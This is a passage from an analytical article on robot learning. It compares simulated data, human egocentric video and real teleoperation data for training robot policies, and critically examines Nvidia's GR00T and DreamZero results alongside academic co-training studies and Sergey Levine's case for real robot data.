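Simulation also made it easier to cover more situations. The researchers generated extra data with different starting points, different positions on the table and a different object to move. Across 100 real trials of such changes, the resulting policies succeeded 69% of the time, compared with 23% for the policies trained on real demonstrations. The real demonstrations covered only the original layout, so the comparison mainly shows the value of the extra coverage. Real demonstrations of the new layouts might have helped as much, but someone would have had to record them.

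Yang and colleagues also tried to automate the demonstrations further. They gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the same source recordings and complete information about the simulated scene, and had it generate 100 demonstrations for each of two of the tasks. The model took at least five hours to produce 50 successful demonstrations, and the policies trained on them succeeded in 4 of 40 real trials. On the basket task, it produced no successful demonstrations in more than eight hours.

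### Nvidia's results at ICRA 2026

At the 2026 International Conference on Robotics and Automation (ICRA), Nvidia presented robots trained in simulation for navigation, grasping and assembly. Nvidia's summary gives success rates for most of them but the number of trials for only a few.

In *COMPASS*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) built a navigation system for robots with different bodies. They started with a policy that imitates conventional navigation software. They then trained a correction to its commands for each robot, as Guo and colleagues did for assembly, but in Isaac Lab rather than on the real machine. Finally, they combined the corrected policies into one.

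In simulation, the correction raised the success rate of Nvidia's wheeled robot Carter from 38–51% to 72–92%, depending on the environment, with 640 trials in each. According to Nvidia, COMPASS also succeeded in around 80% of 20 real-world trials on wheeled robots and humanoids without using any real robot data. With so few trials, the true rate could be anywhere from about 56% to 94%. The summary gives no real-world result for the base policy, so the trials don't show how much the correction helped outside simulation.

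*Physical AI for Intralogistics* (Abi Hana, Zaitouni and colleagues, 2026) later compared COMPASS with a system already used in warehouses. The researchers ran it on a wheeled transport robot made by Idealworks, where most of them work. They trained COMPASS in a digital copy of the company's research centre and used Cosmos to make half of the training footage look more realistic. This raised the success rate across four real scenarios from 65.3% to 91.7%.

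The company's existing navigation software scored 8.3 points higher still, which implies a perfect score. It relies on laser scanners and hand-written planning rules rather than learned behaviour. Idealworks is interested in COMPASS because engineers have to retune the existing software for every new robot and site. Training in simulation would save some of that work, but somebody still has to build a digital copy of each site.

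Nvidia generated 2 million simulated grasping trajectories with 8,000 objects and trained a policy called Grasp-MPC on the successes and failures. The policy keeps correcting the hand's movement as it approaches an object. On real robots, it picked up unfamiliar objects from cluttered tables and shelves about 75% of the time, compared with 41% for the baseline.

Assembly depended more on real practice. SPARR, a method from Guo and colleagues, corrects a simulation-trained policy on the real robot and shortened assembly times by around 30%. A second method, Refinery, learns multi-step assemblies and tries to finish each step with the part well positioned for the next. It succeeded 91% of the time in simulation, nearly 11% better than the baselines on average, and Nvidia describes its real-world results as comparable.

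Results from PEEK suggest that policies trained in simulation can fail badly without extra help. PEEK uses a vision-language model to highlight the important parts of a camera image and fade out the rest. Nvidia reports that this made one policy trained purely in simulation 41 times as accurate in the real world. If accuracy means success rate, the original policy succeeded at most about 2.4% of the time, since the improved rate can't exceed 100%.

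### Mixing simulated and real demonstrations

In co-training, one policy learns from simulated and real demonstrations together. The training software draws a share α of its examples from simulation and the rest from real recordings, so the policy minimises

total error = α · error on simulated data + (1 − α) · error on real data

Maddukuri, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim-and-Real Co-Training*, tested this on three kitchen tasks with a Franka arm and three table-top tasks with a GR-1 humanoid. They had 50 real demonstrations per task for the arm and 20 for the humanoid, and added two kinds of simulated data. One was an existing collection of household tasks, which for the arm included rough versions of the three real kitchen tasks. The other came from simulations they built to resemble the real tasks, with the same types of objects and similar camera views.

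| Training data | Average success on real robots |
|---|---|
| Real only | 45.3% |
| Real and existing simulations | 76.8% |
| Real and purpose-built simulations | 81.1% |
| All three | 83.2% |

The existing collection gave most of the benefit, even though nobody designed it for these experiments. The averages combine 10 to 36 trials per task and give half credit on the humanoid for picking up an object without placing it. They also use the best of three checkpoints for every policy, so all four figures may be somewhat high, but that doesn't explain a gap of more than 30 points.

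The mixing ratio α, the share of training samples drawn from simulation, made a big difference. For moving a cup with the humanoid, the best setting was 99%. With 1,000 simulated demonstrations and 20 real ones of similar length, each simulated demonstration then appears about twice as often as each real one. At 50%, each real demonstration appears 50 times as often as each simulated one, so half of the training repeats the same 20 recordings. At 99.9%, the real demonstrations are almost absent. Raising α above 99% reduced success from 95% to as low as 60%, slightly below the 65% achieved with real data alone.

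Two of the experiments also show what happens when operators record more real demonstrations instead. For closing a cabinet door, doubling the real demonstrations from 50 to 100 raised success from 10% to 80%, while adding simulated data to the original 50 raised it to 100%. For a harder task, in which the humanoid passes a Rubik's cube from one hand to the other by way of the table, the results were:

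- 15% with 50 real demonstrations
- 30% with 100 real demonstrations
- 50% with 50 real and 1,000 simulated demonstrations

Adding 1,000 simulated demonstrations thus helped more than adding 50 real ones, so on this task a real demonstration was worth fewer than 20 simulated ones. But when the researchers used their existing collection of simulated demonstrations, in which the robot always works with one hand, the real robot also used only one hand and almost never completed the task.

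### Why the next simulated demonstration is worth less

*Empirical Analysis of Sim-and-Real Cotraining of Diffusion Policies for Planar Pushing* (Wei, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) examines a single task in much more detail: a robot arm pushes a T-shaped block across a table into a target position. A person recorded the real demonstrations, and a planning program made up to 2,000 simulated ones for the real-robot tests.

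| Real demonstrations | Real only | Best mixture |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| 50 | 10 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| 150 | 20 of 20 | No improvement |

With 150 real demonstrations, the policy already succeeded every time, so simulated data couldn't raise its score. With 10, simulated data helped a great deal but didn't make the policy reliable. Wei and colleagues looked at which training examples most resembled the robot's actions at each moment. On the real robot, these were mostly real examples, even though the policy had learned from ten times as many simulated ones. The simulated examples mattered mainly in situations that were missing from the real recordings.

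Simulated data becomes less useful as the amount of real data grows. Suppose a robot's real training data shows a block in only a few positions. A simulated demonstration starting from a new position may teach the robot something it needs. After operators have recorded most positions, another simulated demonstration is more likely to repeat what the real data already shows, with slightly incorrect physics. Additional simulated data also becomes less useful as the amount of simulation grows, because simulation eventually fills all the gaps it can.

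The researchers measured this with a second simulator standing in for the real world, which let them run many more tests. They found that the policy's prediction error on new examples followed a power law:

L ∝ S^(−0.332) · R^(−0.397)

Here S is the number of simulated demonstrations and R is the number from the stand-in for reality. The formula implies that one more simulated demonstration reduces the error, L, by about 0.332 · L/S. Increasing R from 10 to 150 cuts L by about two-thirds, so each additional simulated demonstration removes about two-thirds less error.

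By the same formula, one additional real demonstration reduces the error as much as about 1.2 · S/R additional simulated ones. That ratio is 12 to one with 50 real and 500 simulated demonstrations, and 48 to one with 50 real and 2,000 simulated. No single number can therefore express how much simulation replaces an hour of real data, even for one task. The ratio rises as a company adds simulated demonstrations. It falls if operators record more real data while S stays fixed, because real demonstrations also have diminishing returns.

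Prediction error falls predictably as simulated data grows, which is encouraging for Nvidia's argument. But halving the error with simulated data alone would take about eight times as much data, and lower prediction error doesn't always mean more completed tasks. In the same experiments, success rates levelled off as the simulated data grew towards 4,000 demonstrations, and only more data from the target environment raised the level at which they plateaued.

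The levelling-off point depends on the task. Maddukuri and colleagues trained a humanoid to move objects between four pairs of containers and tested it with objects it hadn't seen. With 200 real demonstrations, it scored 30.6%, and adding 4,000 simulated ones raised this to 70.8%. Simulation still helped with 400 real demonstrations, the most they tried. A robot that has to handle many objects faces more situations missing from its training than one that always pushes the same block.

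### Policies need to tell simulation from reality

Wei and colleagues found that removing all visual differences between simulated and real data made their policy slightly worse. The physics of the two environments still differed, so each required a different way of pushing the block, and the policy could no longer distinguish the environments from the images. Adding a label that identified the environment restored the lost performance. Identical images helped when the physics also matched.

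Accurate physics mattered more for pushing than for grasping. Wei and colleagues gained 15.5 percentage points by removing the last physics difference between their two simulators. Maddukuri and colleagues tuned their simulator's physics for the cup task, and the result stayed at 95%. How a pushed block slides depends on friction and how its weight is distributed, but a firmly held cup moves with the hand even if the simulator has its weight slightly wrong.

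*A Mechanistic Analysis of Sim-and-Real Co-Training in Generative Robot Policies* (Lei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined the lists of numbers that a policy's network produces from camera images. Policies trained on both simulated and real data did best when the numbers for the two were similar but still distinguishable. If simulated and real mugs produce completely different numbers, what the policy learns in simulation doesn't carry over to the real robot. If they produce the same numbers, the policy mixes up the movements suited to simulation with those suited to the real world.

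The researchers built a training method around this finding. It labels each example as simulated or real and trains the rest of the network to make the two hard to tell apart. They tested it on fitting a nut, hanging up a mug and putting a mug away, with 50 real and about 3,000 simulated demonstrations per task. Training on real data alone gave 25 successes in 90 real-world trials, ordinary co-training gave 46 and the new method gave 63.

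These totals use the best of three mixing ratios for each task, chosen after the tests, so they probably overstate what a developer would get on the first try. For putting the mug away, ordinary co-training succeeded in 16 of 30 trials with 98% simulated data and in 7 with 70%, while training on real data alone succeeded in 8. For hanging the mug up, 90% worked best. Developers currently have to find the best ratio by trial and error, and testing each one takes time on a real robot.

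Mixing real and simulated data can also produce worse results than simulation alone. When Yang and colleagues combined their 800 simulated demonstrations per task with 100 real ones, the humanoid succeeded in 32 of 60 trials, down from 40 with only simulated data. To find out why, they trained a policy on real demonstrations with a banana at one end of a table and simulated ones with it at the other. With the banana at the simulated end, this policy succeeded in two of five trials, compared with four for a policy trained only on simulation.

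The researchers then replayed the simulated movements on the real robot and replaced the simulated images with real ones, keeping the commands the same. A policy trained on this mixture succeeded in all ten trials, five at each end of the table. The simulated commands were evidently good enough, and the difference in appearance caused the trouble. Perhaps the policy had learned to follow the real demonstrations whenever an image looked real, even at the end of the table that none of them covered.

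The order of training may matter as well. *Sim-and-Human Co-training for Data-Efficient and Scene-Generalizable Bimanual Manipulation* (2026) compares two ways of combining simulation, human video and 80 real robot recordings. Fine-tuning on the robot recordings at the end gave 75% success, while mixing everything from the start gave 55%. But Wei and colleagues had found that mixing simulated and real data worked better than training on one and then the other. The newer test had only 20 trials per policy and included human video, so it doesn't settle which method is better.

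More simulated data doesn't help a model that can't learn the task. *RoboMIND 2.0* (2025) reports real-robot tests of models trained on equal amounts of real and simulated data, and then on five times as much simulated data as real data. A model called XR-1 improved from 80% to 90% on one difficult task and from 50% to 70% on another. ACT, an older method, scored zero on both tasks with every mixture.

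### Results on real robots

For mixtures, the table gives the best result that each group of researchers reported.

| Task | Synthetic data | Real robot data | Real-world success | Baseline | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick and place in four rooms | 1.7 million trajectories across all tasks and robots | None | 79.2% | 39.2% (π0.5) | *MolmoB0T* |
| Same task, π0's architecture | Same dataset | None | 46.7% | 9.2% (π0) | *MolmoB0T* |
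| Opening doors | 79,000 trajectories | None | 2 of 9 | None | *MolmoB0T* |
| Walking and handling objects | 800 demonstrations per task | None in fine-tuning | 66.7% | 46.7% (100 real demonstrations per task) | Yang and colleagues |
| Navigation, several robots | Practice in Isaac Lab | None | About 80% of 20 trials | Not given | Nvidia |
| Warehouse navigation | Practice in a digital copy, plus Cosmos footage | None | 91.7% | 100% (existing software) | Abi Hana and colleagues |
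| Grasping in clutter | 2 million trajectories | Not given | About 75% | 41% | Nvidia |
| Fitting parts together | Practice in Isaac Lab | Half an hour of practice per task, plus 20 initial successes | 95% to 100% | About 70% (simulation only) | Guo and colleagues |
| Six kitchen and table-top tasks | Thousands of demonstrations per task | 20 or 50 demonstrations per task | 83.2% | 45.3% (real only) | Maddukuri and colleagues |
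| Pushing a block | Up to 2,000 demonstrations | 10 demonstrations | 14 of 20 | 2 of 20 (real only) | Wei and colleagues |
| Pushing a block | Up to 2,000 demonstrations | 50 demonstrations | 19 of 20 | 10 of 20 (real only) | Wei and colleagues |
| Fitting a nut and handling mugs | About 3,000 demonstrations per task | 50 demonstrations per task | 63 of 90 | 25 of 90 (real only) | Lei and colleagues |

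## The human video and real robot data in Nvidia's own models

In April 2026, a month after the "compute is data" keynote, Nvidia released the robot model GR00T N1.7 on a different premise, that "human data is the most scalable source of robot intelligence" (Nvidia, 2026). The human data is egocentric video, which people film with a head-mounted camera while they do a task. GR00T 2, which followed in November, learned from about twenty times as much of this video, and from seven times as much real robot data as GR00T N1.

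### From a head camera to a robot's fingers

Zheng, Niu and colleagues (2026), most of them at Nvidia, describe the research behind GR00T N1.7 in *EgoScale*. They trained a VLA on 20,854 hours of video from homes, shops, factories and repair workshops. It shows 6,015 tasks and 43,237 objects, but it contains no robot commands, so software has to work out what the commands would have been:

1. One program estimates how the camera moved, and another locates 21 points on the hand in each frame.
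2. Multiplying the camera's pose by the wrist's pose relative to the camera gives the wrist's pose in the room, W. If a person turns their head while holding a cup still, the hand slides across the image but W stays the same.
3. As in Cosmos 3, the software records relative movement. Here it measures from W_0, the wrist pose at the start of a short sequence: change_t = inverse(W_0) · W_t.
4. For the fingers, the software searches for joint angles that reproduce the person's hand pose on a Sharpa robot hand, which has 22 joints, without bending any joint past its limit.

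The policy then learns to predict these movements from the image and a written instruction, much as it would with teleoperation data. Human video includes no robot joint positions, so the network receives a learned placeholder instead.

The finger labels were essential. When Zheng and colleagues trained a policy on wrist movements alone, it did poorly on every task, often gripping tools too weakly or closing the hand too soon. Labels for fingertip positions helped on some tasks, but small errors in those positions could produce impossible finger angles.

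Estimates from ordinary video are noisy, especially when an object hides part of the hand. The researchers therefore included 829 hours recorded with Apple Vision Pro headsets, which track hands more accurately. Nvidia has since released EgoHand, a model that reconstructs hand motion in three dimensions. According to Docca, Nvidia trained EgoHand with data from Noitom Robotics, so the tool that labels the video also depends on recorded data.

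After this pretraining, the policy has learned how people move but has never controlled a robot. Zheng and colleagues recorded a much smaller dataset to connect human movement to robot control. It covers 344 table-top tasks, with about 30 human and five robot recordings of each, or roughly 50 hours of people and four hours of robots. The people wore the same gloves and wrist trackers that operators use for teleoperation, and the cameras were placed where the robot's cameras sit. The policy could then learn how its robot hand looks and responds when making movements already covered in the human data.

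Finally, the researchers trained the policy on robot demonstrations of each test task. They used 100 demonstrations per task, except for rolling up a shirt, which needed only 20. Across five tasks, including sorting cards and moving liquid with a syringe, the full procedure raised the average success rate by 54% over a policy without pretraining.

In another test, the researchers gave the policy a single robot demonstration of a new task. It scored 0.88 out of 1 at folding a shirt and 0.55 at unscrewing bottles, while policies trained without the human video or without the matched recordings failed. But the policy also had 100 human demonstrations of shirt folding and 100 for each bottle, recorded with the gloves and matching cameras. The method replaced 99 or more robot demonstrations with human ones, which are easier to record but still take a person's time.

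### A scaling law for human video

To test how much the amount of video matters, Zheng and colleagues pretrained policies on 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 10,000 and 20,000 hours of it. They skipped the matched recordings and trained each policy on the same robot demonstrations. Average task completion on the real robot rose from 0.30 with 1,000 hours to 0.71 with 20,000.

They also measured how well each policy predicted hand movements in 2,000 human recordings that it had not seen. They fitted the average squared error, L, with the formula

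L = 0.024 − 0.003 · ln(D)

where D is the number of hours of human video. The fit is extremely close, with an R² of 0.9983, where 1 would mean that the formula explains all the variation. As printed, though, the formula can't be right, because it gives a negative error above about 3,000 hours and a squared error can't be negative. It would make sense if D were in thousands of hours. The error would then fall from 0.024 to 0.015 over the range tested, dropping by about 0.002 with each doubling of the data.

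Whatever the correct units, the formula predicts the same improvement from every doubling. Going from 10,000 to 20,000 hours should help as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000 did, but it takes ten times as much extra video. Each additional hour therefore helps less than the one before. Zheng and colleagues report "no evidence of diminishing returns", which is true per doubling but not per hour.

Task completion rose by an average of 9.5 percentage points per doubling. At that rate, three more doublings, to about 160,000 hours, would bring the score close to its maximum. The researchers don't extrapolate beyond 20,000 hours, and the straight-line trend on a logarithmic scale has to level off eventually because neither the error nor the score can improve without limit.

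The completion score also includes partial credit, so a score of 0.71 doesn't mean that the robot finished 71% of its attempts. In the card task, picking a single card out of the deck earns 0.5, and putting it in the holder incorrectly earns 0.7.

Still, this is the closest thing Nvidia has to the curve that the boldest reading of "compute is data" requires. It measures performance on a physical robot and keeps the amount of robot data fixed. But what increases along the curve is the hours of video that people film of themselves. With more processors, a company can label and learn from that video faster, but it still needs people to record more video to move further along the curve.

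*GigaWorld-Policy-0.6* (2026), a paper from researchers outside Nvidia, reports a similar trend in five policies pretrained with between zero and 7,831 hours of egocentric video. On four tasks that require dexterity, with 20 real-world trials each, the success rate rose with every increase in human video, and the first quarter of the video gave a large improvement. The robot data, the simulated data and the number of training steps were the same for all five policies, so longer training can't explain the gains.

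A survey of robot hands, *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026), questions how much of EgoScale's gain depends on a robot hand that closely resembles a human one. Zheng and colleagues' tests on a Unitree G1 humanoid with three-fingered hands provide some evidence. Pretraining on human video raised success by more than 30 percentage points on both tasks. But the policy had also trained on recordings of the G1 itself, and a three-fingered hand can still copy many human grasps. The method may help much less with suction cups or other grippers that don't work like hands.

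Zheng and colleagues make a more modest claim than the slogan: "Rather than replacing robot data, large-scale human demonstrations dramatically amplify its effectiveness."

GR00T N1.7 also used a good deal of robot data. In a guide for developers, Nvidia says it pretrained the model on about 32,000 hours of real demonstrations and human video, plus about 8,000 hours of simulated attempts. If EgoScale's 20,854 hours make up all the human video, the remaining 11,000 or so hours are robot demonstrations. That would be more than the "few thousand hours" of teleoperation used for the previous version, N1.6. Simulation made up a fifth of N1.7's total, compared with 31% synthetic data in GR00T N1.

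### World action models

World action models, which predict video and commands together, are attractive partly because they don't need an action label for every clip. This makes human video even more useful to them.

At GTC in March 2026, Nvidia previewed a model of this kind called GR00T N2. The company said it helps robots succeed at new tasks in new places "more than twice as often" as leading VLAs. GR00T N2 builds on DreamZero, which Ye, Ge and colleagues (2026) at Nvidia introduced a month earlier in *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies*.

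A VLA predicts only commands, and its underlying model learned from still images and text, so it may recognise a shoelace but have little idea how one comes undone. It has to learn movement from robot trajectories. DreamZero starts with Wan2.1, a video generator with 14 billion parameters that has already learned from web video how scenes change. Ye and colleagues split the robot's problem into two parts:

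p(video, actions | past, instruction) = p(video | past, instruction) · p(actions | past, video)

Here p stands for probability. The first factor on the right is video generation, which Wan2.1 can already do for everyday scenes. The second is what an inverse dynamics model predicts. DreamZero learns both in one network.

DreamGen had used the same two steps to make training data ahead of time. DreamZero performs them while the robot is working:

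1. The model receives recent camera images, the robot's joint positions and the instruction.
2. It generates a short video of what should happen next, together with 48 commands that cover the next 1.6 seconds.
3. The robot starts to carry out the commands while the model prepares the next set.
4. New camera images replace the predicted ones in the model's memory, so mistakes in one prediction don't carry over to later ones.

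All this takes a lot of computing. On a single GPU, a simple version needed 5.7 seconds to produce 1.6 seconds of movement, so the robot would have spent most of its time waiting. Ye and colleagues cut the computing time to 0.15 seconds on Nvidia's GB200 processors, partly by training the model to produce commands while the video it generates is still blurry.

Ye and colleagues used about 500 hours of robot data, which operators collected by teleoperating the AgiBot G1, a two-armed robot on wheels. They worked in 22 places, including homes, restaurants and supermarkets, and an average recording lasted 4.4 minutes and contained about 42 small tasks. Robot datasets usually repeat a few tasks many times, but Ye and colleagues found that DreamZero learned more from varied recordings than from the same number of hours of repetitive ones. They also trained a separate version for the Franka arm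 on the DROID dataset.

### The test behind "more than twice as often"

The researchers compared DreamZero with GR00T N1.6 and Physical Intelligence's π0.5. All the tests used unfamiliar objects in rooms that were not in the training data. "New tasks" means actions that DreamZero's robot data didn't include, such as ironing or untying shoelaces.

| Test | Trials per model | DreamZero | Best pretrained VLA |
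|---|---|---|---|
| AgiBot, familiar tasks: average progress | 80 | 62.2% | 27.4% |
| AgiBot, new tasks: average progress | 80 | 39.5% | 16.3% |
| Franka, new tasks: average progress | 40 | 49% | 33% |
| Franka, new tasks: full success | 40 | 22.5% | 12.5% |

On the AgiBot, DreamZero scored more than twice as high as the VLAs on progress, which measures how far the robot got through a task. A robot can score points on many tasks without finishing any. Ye and colleagues noticed that the VLAs often reached for an object and tried to grasp it regardless of the instruction, which earned them some of their points.

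In the Franka results on new tasks, DreamZero fully completed 9 of 40 attempts, GR00T N1.6 completed 5 and π0.5 completed 3. DreamZero's total is 1.8 times the better VLA's, but with so few trials a difference of four could be chance. "More than twice as often" therefore fits the progress scores on one robot better than the completed tasks.

The pretrained VLAs had learned from thousands of hours of recordings from various robots before they trained on the same 500 hours as DreamZero. The researchers also trained VLAs on those 500 hours alone, and these made almost no progress on either familiar or new tasks. DreamZero thus seems to have learned from web video much of what the VLAs had to learn from robot data.

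Model size may explain some of the difference. Ye and colleagues trained every model for the same number of steps, with the same number of examples per step, and describe the computing budgets as comparable. But a 14-billion-parameter model that generates video does far more computing per example than a typical VLA such as GR00T N1.7, which has 3 billion parameters. In a way this helps Nvidia's case, since a larger model got more out of the same recordings.

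Most of DreamZero's failures came from errors in the video it generated, which the robot then followed. Better video models should therefore make better robot policies, and Ye and colleagues found that a larger video model did improve the robot's actions.

DreamZero can also learn a new task from video that contains no commands. Adding 12 minutes of video of people or 20 minutes of video of another robot improved its performance on unseen tasks by more than 42% relative to its earlier score. Another test used 30 minutes of recordings to adapt the AgiBot version to the YAM, a different robot with two arms. The adapted model could still follow instructions for tasks not in those recordings.

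DreamZero achieved its main results without synthetic data. None of its robot recordings came from a simulator, and it completed some of the 100 tasks in the simulated benchmark Genie Sim 3.0 without training on the benchmark's 10,000 hours of simulated data. Half an hour of suitable robot data was enough to adapt it to a new robot body.

World action models still have weaknesses because they learn mostly from ordinary video. Nvidia's *What Is a World Action Model?* warns that flat images convey depth imperfectly, so a robot may stop short of an object or overshoot it even when its predicted video looks right. Moving a model to a very different robot body also remains difficult.

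### Cosmos 3 as a robot policy

Cosmos 3 can generate commands and video together too, but it needs further training before it can control a particular robot. Nvidia turned the model, which was built to produce synthetic data, into a policy by post-training it on real teleoperation data from DROID. It released the result as Cosmos3-Nano-Policy-DROID, along with a smaller Edge version that runs on a robot's own computer.

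Nvidia's *Beyond VLAs* reports that starting from Cosmos 3 raised the success rate on RoboLab, a simulated benchmark, from 28.1% to 36.8%. The training recipe, data and amount of computing in this last stage stayed the same, so the improvement must come from what the model had learned earlier. That earlier training used robot recordings and footage of people's hands, as well as web video and Nvidia's synthetic clips. The experiment doesn't show which of these mattered or test whether the improvement carries over to a real robot arm.

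General-purpose AI models now do much better on RoboLab. In October 2026, Nvidia reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, working through agent software, completed 74.8% of tasks on the RoboLab-120 benchmark. 易 (2026) describes the result in *英伟达的夏天，具身模型公司的冬天？*, an article on the Chinese technology site Huxiu. GPT-6 Astra beat several specialised robot models, but it took an average of 18.56 seconds to choose each action. That delay may be acceptable for stacking boxes, but it is too long for catching a slipping cup.

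### What GR00T 2 learned from

Nvidia introduced the finished successor to the GTC preview, now called GR00T 2, on 9 November 2026. It is a world action model built on Cosmos. Docca's announcement mentions training on 100,000 hours of human egocentric video that Nvidia has made public, but this is only part of the total. 易 gives Nvidia's figures for pretraining as:

- about 403,000 hours of egocentric human video
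- 10,000 hours of people doing tasks with handheld grippers
- 23,500 hours of robot teleoperation

Eastmoney's *英伟达发布新一代世界动作模型GR00T 2* (2026) reports essentially the same numbers. A person carries and squeezes the handheld grippers, so the recordings show a robot-like gripper at work without a robot.

The human video is about 19 times what EgoScale used, close to the 20-fold increase from 1,000 to 20,000 hours in EgoScale's scaling law. In one of Nvidia's experiments, training on more human video raised average progress on 72 real-robot tasks from 50% to 70%. This suggests that additional video still helps, but Nvidia doesn't report how many hours each version used, so the result can't show whether the law continued to hold.

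The best-known results come from 50 tasks that the target robot had never performed. Without demonstrations of those tasks, GR00T 2 completed 40 of them at least once. This measure is lenient because more attempts make at least one success more likely. A policy that succeeds 20% of the time has an 89% chance of at least one success in ten attempts. The average success rate without demonstrations was 40%. Since the robot never completed ten of the tasks, it must have succeeded about half the time on the other 40.

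Fine-tuning on one demonstration per task raised the average to 71%, and fine-tuning on five raised it to 95%. The five demonstrations for a task amount to less than three minutes of robot data, and fine-tuning took about 30 minutes on a single RTX 5090, a graphics card for desktop computers. At that rate, the demonstrations for all 50 tasks would last less than two and a half hours. EgoScale had used 100 demonstrations for most of its tasks, though those tasks may have been harder.

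These results also show how valuable a little robot data can be. Even after a model had trained on more than 400,000 hours of human video, about half a minute of data from the target robot doing the target task added 31 percentage points.

Nvidia has also tried teaching robots new tasks without any robot demonstrations of them. A robot shown only human demonstrations of the task lined a laboratory funnel with filter paper and wetted the paper in 65% of attempts. A YAM arm that had learned from handheld-gripper recordings assembled a toy truck in 60% of attempts. 易 points out that the robot still needs some general recordings of its own movements so that the model can learn how its body works.

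For longer jobs, a separate reasoning model can plan the steps, check GR00T 2's work and intervene when a part falls. In tests with three kinds of toys, the robot assembled 97 or 98 out of 100 with this help, compared with 71 to 84 without it. A lighter version called Turbo runs on the Jetson Thor computer inside a Unitree G1 humanoid and takes about 0.12 seconds to predict the robot's next movements.

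Almost all these figures come from Nvidia's own experiments. Nvidia planned to release GR00T 2's weights and code in December 2026, which would let other laboratories repeat the tests. 易 notes that the model hasn't yet proved reliable over long periods in complex factories. Foxconn is applying it to server manufacturing, and Siemens is evaluating it for industrial work.

### Less teleoperation per task, more recording overall

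None of the three kinds of data in GR00T 2's reported mixture is synthetic. Simulation helped train Cosmos, and MicroAGI used it in the reinforcement learning that prepared GR00T 2 for its cable-swapping robot. But the general skills that make five demonstrations sufficient come mainly from recordings of people and robots in the real world.

Nvidia has greatly reduced the teleoperation needed for each new task, but not the total. GR00T 2's 23,500 hours of robot recordings would take one operator almost 12 years of full-time work, even if every paid hour produced an hour of usable data. The share of robot recordings in training hours fell from 39% for GR00T N1 to about 5% for GR00T 2 because human video grew much faster.

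Human video is cheaper than teleoperation because it needs no robot, and people can often record it while doing their normal jobs. But as with teleoperation, collecting more of it takes more human labour. At 2,000 hours a year, 403,000 hours is about 200 years of work for one person.

For companies that use Nvidia's models, the claim that real-world data is "no longer the moat" may come true anyway. A small robot maker could download GR00T 2, record five demonstrations of a task and fine-tune the model overnight on one graphics card. Five would be enough because Nvidia had already gathered hundreds of thousands of hours of data and shared the resulting model. If that works outside Nvidia's laboratories, private recordings of ordinary household tasks will be worth less. Recordings of unusual machines, delicate materials and rare failures may keep their value.

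## Researchers and companies that put real robot data first

Sergey Levine and Ken Goldberg think that general-purpose robots will depend mainly on data from real robots. Levine wants companies to record far more of it, while Goldberg wants them to sell useful robots first and collect data as those robots work. Both made their arguments in 2025, before the "compute is data" keynote. Nvidia doesn't come up in an interview Levine gave two months after the keynote. Direct responses to the March 2026 announcements came mostly from analysts and journalists.

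### Levine's case against substitutes

Levine's essay *Sporks of AGI* (2025) is about three substitutes for robot data: simulation, video of people, and recordings made with handheld grippers. A spork is part spoon and part fork, and does neither job very well. The argument has four steps:

1. People have to design the link between a substitute and the robot. For example, they choose a simulator's physics or write the software that converts a human hand's pose into a robot's.
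2. The substitute therefore shows only some of the behaviour that works on the real robot, mixed with some that doesn't.
3. What a model learns from the substitute helps the robot only in situations that the model treats as the same in both.
4. A stronger model is better at telling the two apart, so there are fewer such situations.

Suppose mugs in a simulator are slightly too easy to grip, so a light pinch will lift them. A weak model may pinch real mugs too lightly. If the simulated mugs also have cleaner shadows, a stronger model may learn to pinch lightly when the shadows are clean and firmly when they aren't. This fits the training data better, but the simulated examples no longer teach the model anything about real mugs. Developers could make the simulated and real images look alike, but Levine objects that this lobotomises the model by hiding details it could have used.

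One reader called the argument "in essence a tautology", because real data is obviously the best training data. The reader thought the harder question was how much of it a robot needs, since a tennis player can build most of the necessary skill in drills and then adjust to real opponents. Levine replied that many readers had found the essay obvious, half of them thinking it obviously right and half obviously wrong, but did not address how much real data a robot needs. Another reader suggested that simulators might improve faster than models learn to tell simulation from reality.

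Experiments support parts of the argument. Wei and colleagues found that hiding the visual differences between simulated and real data made a policy slightly worse when the physics still differed, as Levine would expect. But Lei and colleagues found that policies did best when simulated and real images were similar but distinguishable. A model can apparently tell the two apart and still learn from both, which casts doubt on the third step of the argument.

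A study from Levine's company, Physical Intelligence, complicates the fourth step. In *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues (2025) trained policies on both human video and robot data. They varied the diversity of the robot data used in pretraining, then tested the policies in four kinds of situation that appeared only in the human video. The video helped only once the robot data was diverse enough. More broadly trained models got more out of this substitute for robot data, whereas the essay's argument suggests they should get less. But they needed a large amount of real robot data to do so.

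In Automated's May 2026 interview, *Sergey Levine on Why Real-World Data Will Define Physical AI*, Levine said that simulation and video are worth using "on top of models that are trained on lots of real-world data". He gave the example of a pilot who can learn from an unrealistic flight simulator because they already know roughly how the world works.

This seems to conflict with Wei and colleagues' finding that simulated data becomes less useful as the amount of real data grows. But their real and simulated demonstrations all showed the same task, so recording more of one made the other redundant. Kareer and colleagues' human video, however, showed situations that the robot data lacked. Substitutes may therefore become more useful as a model gains general robot experience, and less useful once it has plenty of real data on the specific task.

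MolmoBot is harder for Levine to explain, because it beat his company's π0.5 without training on any recordings of real robots.

Data from a different robot is also a kind of substitute. Levine told Automated that his team asked 33 other laboratories to share their recordings, trained one model on all the data, and sent it to a few of those laboratories to test. Its success rate was on average 50% higher than that of the laboratories' own systems. He takes this as evidence for training on many robots together. But one of the essay's readers argued that a simple gripper differs more from a robot hand with fingers than a human hand does. If so, it isn't clear why gripper recordings should count as real data and video of human hands as a substitute.

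### What real data costs

Levine told Automated that real-world data is "not actually that costly" and that collecting it is no harder than building a house or a bridge. Much of the interest in synthetic data rests on the belief that nobody could record enough real data. Levine thinks collecting enough looks impossible to academics because it takes money and work that researchers don't enjoy, but inventing technology to avoid that work may be harder than doing it.

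Levine gave the example of a list of tasks that his former colleague Benjie Holson published in autumn 2025. Holson expected the tasks, such as making a peanut butter sandwich and washing a frying pan, to be hard for robots. By December, Physical Intelligence had solved almost all of them with its existing model and a little specialised data. Levine said the people collecting the data did the work, and the researchers only tested some models.

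Equipment has also become cheaper. itcanthink's *Maybe Data Really is All You Need*, a roboticist's commentary from before GTC, puts the price of a four-armed teleoperation kit called Mobile ALOHA at a bit over $30,000, about what a single research arm cost when the writer was in graduate school. The writer still expects teleoperation to reach its limits, and robots to collect more of their own data after that.

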